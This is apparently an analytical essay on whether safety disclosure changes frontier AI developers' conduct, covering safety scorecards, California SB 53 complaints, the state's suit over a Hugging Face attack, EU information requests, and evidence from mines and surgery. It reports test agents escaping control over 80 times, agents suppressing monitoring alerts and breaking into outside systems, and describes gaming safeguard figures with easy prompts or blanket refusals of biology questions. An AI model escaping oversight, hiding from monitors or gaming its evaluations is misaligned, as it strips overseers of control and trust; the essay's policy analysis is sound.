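On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

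The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share information that the company would not publish, and could share too much of it. A developer needs to protect its models and unreleased research, and an evaluator would lose access everywhere if companies could not trust it with secrets. But a company that wanted to limit what METR learned could also enforce its confidentiality rules strictly against the people who talk to METR. To judge the two accounts, outsiders would need to see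 the messages, the rules in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff in other teams.

Whichever account is right, other researchers will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. This makes evaluation worse, and the harm is hard to see from outside because reviewers may not realise that the answers they get leave things out.

SB 53 would not clearly have protected the three. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and a private evaluator such as METR is none of these. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked in a June 2024 open letter for a broader process that would let them raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

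Developers could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what staff may share without asking, and who decides when they are unsure. That person should not be in charge of a launch. Before any dismissal of a safety researcher takes effect, the board's safety committee could also review the evidence with the researcher present. The committee would sometimes agree with management, and the remaining staff would then have more reason to trust its approval than a statement from the company.

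## How outsiders use disclosure, and whether it changes conduct

A published commitment changes what a company does only if someone reads it, compares it with the company's conduct, and can penalize the company for any difference. The company also has to expect this before it acts, because by the time a reader complains about a reckless launch, people are already using the model. *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) compared American disclosure rules and found that the rules worked when the information became part of decisions that readers and companies were already making.

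Any of these steps can fail, and their chances of success multiply. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will notice a broken commitment, a 20% chance that the attorney general will then sue, and a 50% chance that the suit will succeed. The expected cost of a $1 million penalty is then $50,000, or about seven minutes of revenue from a model that brings in $10 million a day. But if one customer spends $500 million a year and has a 50% chance of leaving once somebody notices, the developer's expected loss is $125 million in revenue in the first year.

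### What each reader can do

In the hypothetical release, the chief executive launched a model whose safeguards failed 20 times in 1,000 attempts, although the board's safety committee had set a limit of 5. Suppose the company admits this in its system card.

Regulators can demand the evidence behind the admission. If the limit was in the company's published framework, California's attorney general could also seek a penalty. The EU's AI Office can go further and require a developer to restrict a model in Europe or withdraw it.

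A court can act only if someone sues. A person hurt by a weapon built with the model's help could cite the system card as proof that the company knew its safeguards were too weak by its own standard. Campaign groups have a harder time because they can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. Since 2023, an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to fight the practice it is challenging. The nonprofits suing five AI developers under that law may have to rely on that option.

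Large customers can write the commitment into a contract. A bank could require the developer to follow the framework dated 1 March, report any exception to the bank within a week, and give a refund if the bank leaves because of an exception. The contract specifies the date because the developer can rewrite the framework. Small customers have to accept standard terms. In Europe, however, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office through a new reporting channel, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

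An insurer can ask about safeguards before it sells a policy and cancel the policy if the answers were false. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had wrongly said that it protected its systems with two-step logins. The customer agreed to the cancellation within weeks. But insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and an insurer that uses them has no reason to read a system card.

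Journalists can't compel anyone to produce documents, but they can publicize the ones they obtain. OpenAI stopped threatening to take away former employees' shares after the terms of its exit agreements became public. There is also good evidence that bad publicity about one company affects others. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers that received large fines. *Regulation by Publicity* (Johnson, 2020) found that a single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

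Researchers can repeat a developer's tests on the released model, or compare two versions of a framework for missing sentences. They can't penalize the developer themselves, so their findings matter mainly when one of the other readers uses them.

### The scorecards

Few customers or reporters will read twelve safety frameworks, but they can use a scorecard to compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: finding, analysing, treating and governing risks. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it covers as well as anyone could. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%.

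A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median score was 20%. Governance may have the biggest gap because banks and airlines developed most of the methods long ago and AI companies have not adopted them. All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analysis, so a company's practice can improve before a scorecard records it.

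SaferAI's scores have some weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third. The scores also cover Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Scoring involves judgement as well, but SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only disclosure. It awards one point for each of 100 facts that a developer discloses, for example about its training data or how people use its model. Average scores rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall came from harder questions and the addition of new companies, rather than from greater secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI,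 Anthropic and the other large developers mostly scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

The third scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. The table gives some of the July 2026 grades.

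| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

Every company scored at least as well on information sharing as on governance, and each company's lowest score, or joint lowest, was on existential safety. This suggests that companies find it easier to disclose a risk than to control it.

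Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. The panel also knew only what companies had disclosed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how models perform in use, so a good grade does not guarantee a safe product.

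Scorecards get companies to disclose more. In 2024, developers gave the transparency index's researchers information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time for its December 2025 edition. There is much less evidence that scorecards make models safer.

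### What OpenAI's governance score leaves out

OpenAI scored 35% on governance in SaferAI's evaluation, behind Anthropic (49%) and G42 (38%). In the table, each area's points equal its score multiplied by its weight, and the weights add up to 100%.

| Area | Weight | Score | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 6.9 | Clear rules for release decisions (75%), but no risk committee of managers (0%) |
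| Advice and challenge | 20% | 48% | 9.7 | The Safety Advisory Group (90%), but no chief risk officer (0%) |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 5.0 | Some outside checks (50%), but no internal audit (0%) |
| Oversight | 20% | 45% | 9.0 | The board's safety committee (90%), but no other body with oversight (0%) |
| Culture | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | A whistleblower policy that does not rule out retaliation (25%) |
| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 2.7 | Publishes test results for major releases (75%), but says little about sharing information with governments (10%) |

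SaferAI gave OpenAI a zero for having no other body with oversight, even though a nonprofit controls OpenAI's commercial business. SaferAI read only OpenAI's framework, which does not describe the nonprofit's role. Anthropic got 75% on the same criterion because its framework mentions the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If OpenAI had added a paragraph about its nonprofit and also earned 75%, its governance score would have risen to about 43% without any change in how the company works.

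The score also doesn't measure what OpenAI does in practice. The company would have received the same 90% if its safety committee had never met. It received 75% for tracking risks because the framework describes careful evaluations, and it would have received the same score if no monitoring was taking place.

SaferAI acknowledges these limits and gives a good reason for accepting them. Outsiders can't see internal practice, but they can hold a company to what it has written. A director can also use the zero for internal audit to decide what to ask at the next meeting. But I would not choose between two developers based on a difference of a few points.

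### Complaints under California's law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so anyone who finds a broken promise can report it to the attorney general. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has publicly reported OpenAI at least twice.

In February it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, but SB 53 has no such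 rule, so a developer can write a vague promise and wait until a model's release to explain what the promise meant.

The September complaint is harder to answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four categories of risk: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI had graded the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

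OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and the attorney general could find out by asking. Even if a court treated all twelve missing tiers as separate violations, the penalty would be at most $12 million.

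Neither complaint appears to have led to a public enforcement action under SB 53 itself. But the September complaint shows that outsiders can check a specific promise with little effort, since The Midas Project only had to search three public documents for something that should have been there.

### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office is monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with state law. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company in San Francisco.

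The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading, which would break the unfair competition law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The second claim, which doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, is that the testing endangers everyone who uses the internet and is therefore a public nuisance.

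OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major developer has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

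OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company may have counted incidents differently for investigators and the public. Still, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have known about only roughly a third of them. The state complains that it received little beyond the total, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

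The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each incident is a violation, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000. If each misleading communication is a violation, the total could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation, because it counted each communication as a separate violation. Such cases can be slow. A California public nuisance suit against lead paint makers began in 2000 and settled in 2019.

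Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. She could also draw the lesson Bonta presumably intends, that it is dangerous to advertise constant oversight that doesn't exist.

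### Information requests from the EU

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models got additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information from the AI Office after their agents broke into other organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. It has asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue,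 which gives developers some incentive to answer truthfully and fully even before the office finds a violation.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was still a prototype. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack but that developers may not have to report future ones. No finding against either company appears to be public.

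In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about safety. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic has since confirmed that it received a demand for information.

### Mines, tap water and restaurants

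Nobody has measured whether disclosure makes frontier developers safer, because there are few of them and the disclosure laws are new. Better evidence comes from other industries, and the most useful study is of mines.

After the Massey Energy explosion in 2010, Congress required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include each mine's safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their financial reports. The public could already look up this information on a government website, so the law changed only where it appeared and who was likely to see it.

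*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with other mines, before and after the requirement took effect. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Output per hour worked fell by about 0.9%. Evidence from share prices and investment funds' holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety problems.

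The two groups of mines differed in other ways, since companies that report to the commission tend to be larger. Federal inspectors also became stricter after the explosion, which may have affected big owners more, although an effect remained in tests for this. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so some of the decline could be under-reporting. But inspectors write the citations, and the drop in productivity is what one would expect if miners were working more carefully.

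Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a rule that required larger Massachusetts water utilities to mail customers a yearly water quality report. Violations fell by 30% to 44%. Most customers cannot change their water supplier, so the utilities were probably worried about complaints and politicians.

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure, but *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and found no evidence that they reduced food poisoning. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) had found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades. But a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the change, so illness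 was bound to fall afterwards, and it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their rules.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that the adjustment misses and decline to operate.

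*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. After the states published death rates, surgeons operated on healthier people, sicker patients had worse outcomes, and the cost of care rose. New York's own figures showed the adjusted death rate after bypass surgery falling by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Some of that improvement was probably real, since hospitals retrained or removed bad surgeons. But the published rate covered only people who had surgery, so it could improve while heart patients as a whole did worse.

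AI developers have more control over their figures than surgeons did, because they write the test as well as choosing what to test. A developer that had to publish how often its safeguards fail could improve its figure by using easier prompts. It could also make the model refuse every question about biology, which would produce a perfect score but block legitimate questions from many doctors. Outside evaluators would catch both tactics if they chose their own prompts and also counted the harmless questions that the model refuses.

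### How much of this applies to frontier AI

Outsiders read frontier developers' disclosures closely. The Midas Project published its complaint about GPT-6 Astra within two weeks of the model's release, and journalists, rival companies and evaluators go through every major system card.

Comparing conduct with a standard is harder. Government inspectors cite every mine under the same rules, but an AI developer's record consists mostly of its own tests against its own limits. All twelve companies in SaferAI's evaluation scored below 25% on defining, in terms that outsiders could check, how much risk they accept. Mines also have accidents often enough to show a trend, whereas the worst AI accident may happen only once. Near misses, such as escapes from a test environment, are the closest equivalent to citations, so outsiders would learn more from OpenAI's 80 incidents than from more pages of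 policy.

Companies that fall short have mostly faced small consequences so far, although the California suit could change that. Customers have limited leverage because no developer scored above a C+, and switching from a C to a C+ would gain them little. Investors have more leverage. A listed developer such as Anthropic could copy the mining rule by including its incidents, exceptions and overdue fixes in every quarterly report, where its finance chief and largest shareholders would see them.

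At least one example suggests that developers behave differently when they expect someone else to read their records. While collecting records for METR, Anthropic found its fourth case of a model breaking into an outside system.

### Better paperwork and smaller promises

One criticism of disclosure is that it rewards companies that write well. OpenAI could have gained eight points on governance by writing a paragraph. Chemical plants, which have had to report their toxic emissions to the US government since the late 1980s, provide similar evidence. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) found that nearby air monitors did not always confirm the large reductions that plants reported. The mining study is the best answer to this criticism because paperwork alone would not have reduced the number of citations that inspectors wrote. Disclosure can therefore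 change conduct when someone other than the company supplies the numbers.

The more serious charge is that companies respond to scrutiny by promising less. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review safety decisions, but the September version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". It also dropped a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments and removed a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

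Developers are promising less, but it isn't clear that disclosure is the reason. Google DeepMind and xAI made their changes before California's governor signed SB 53, though the bill was already public. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise to stop even if others did not, and competition would have had the same effect even if nobody had read its disclosures. Scorecards give developers at least a slight incentive to make firmer promises, because SaferAI scores "we may" lower than "we will".

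Rules that set a minimum for what companies must promise are a stronger remedy. OpenAI could most easily deal with the complaint about missing risk tiers by deleting the tiers from its framework, which SB 53 would allow as long as the company published its reasons. But OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which covers the same four categories, including loss of control, and requires it to define risk tiers.
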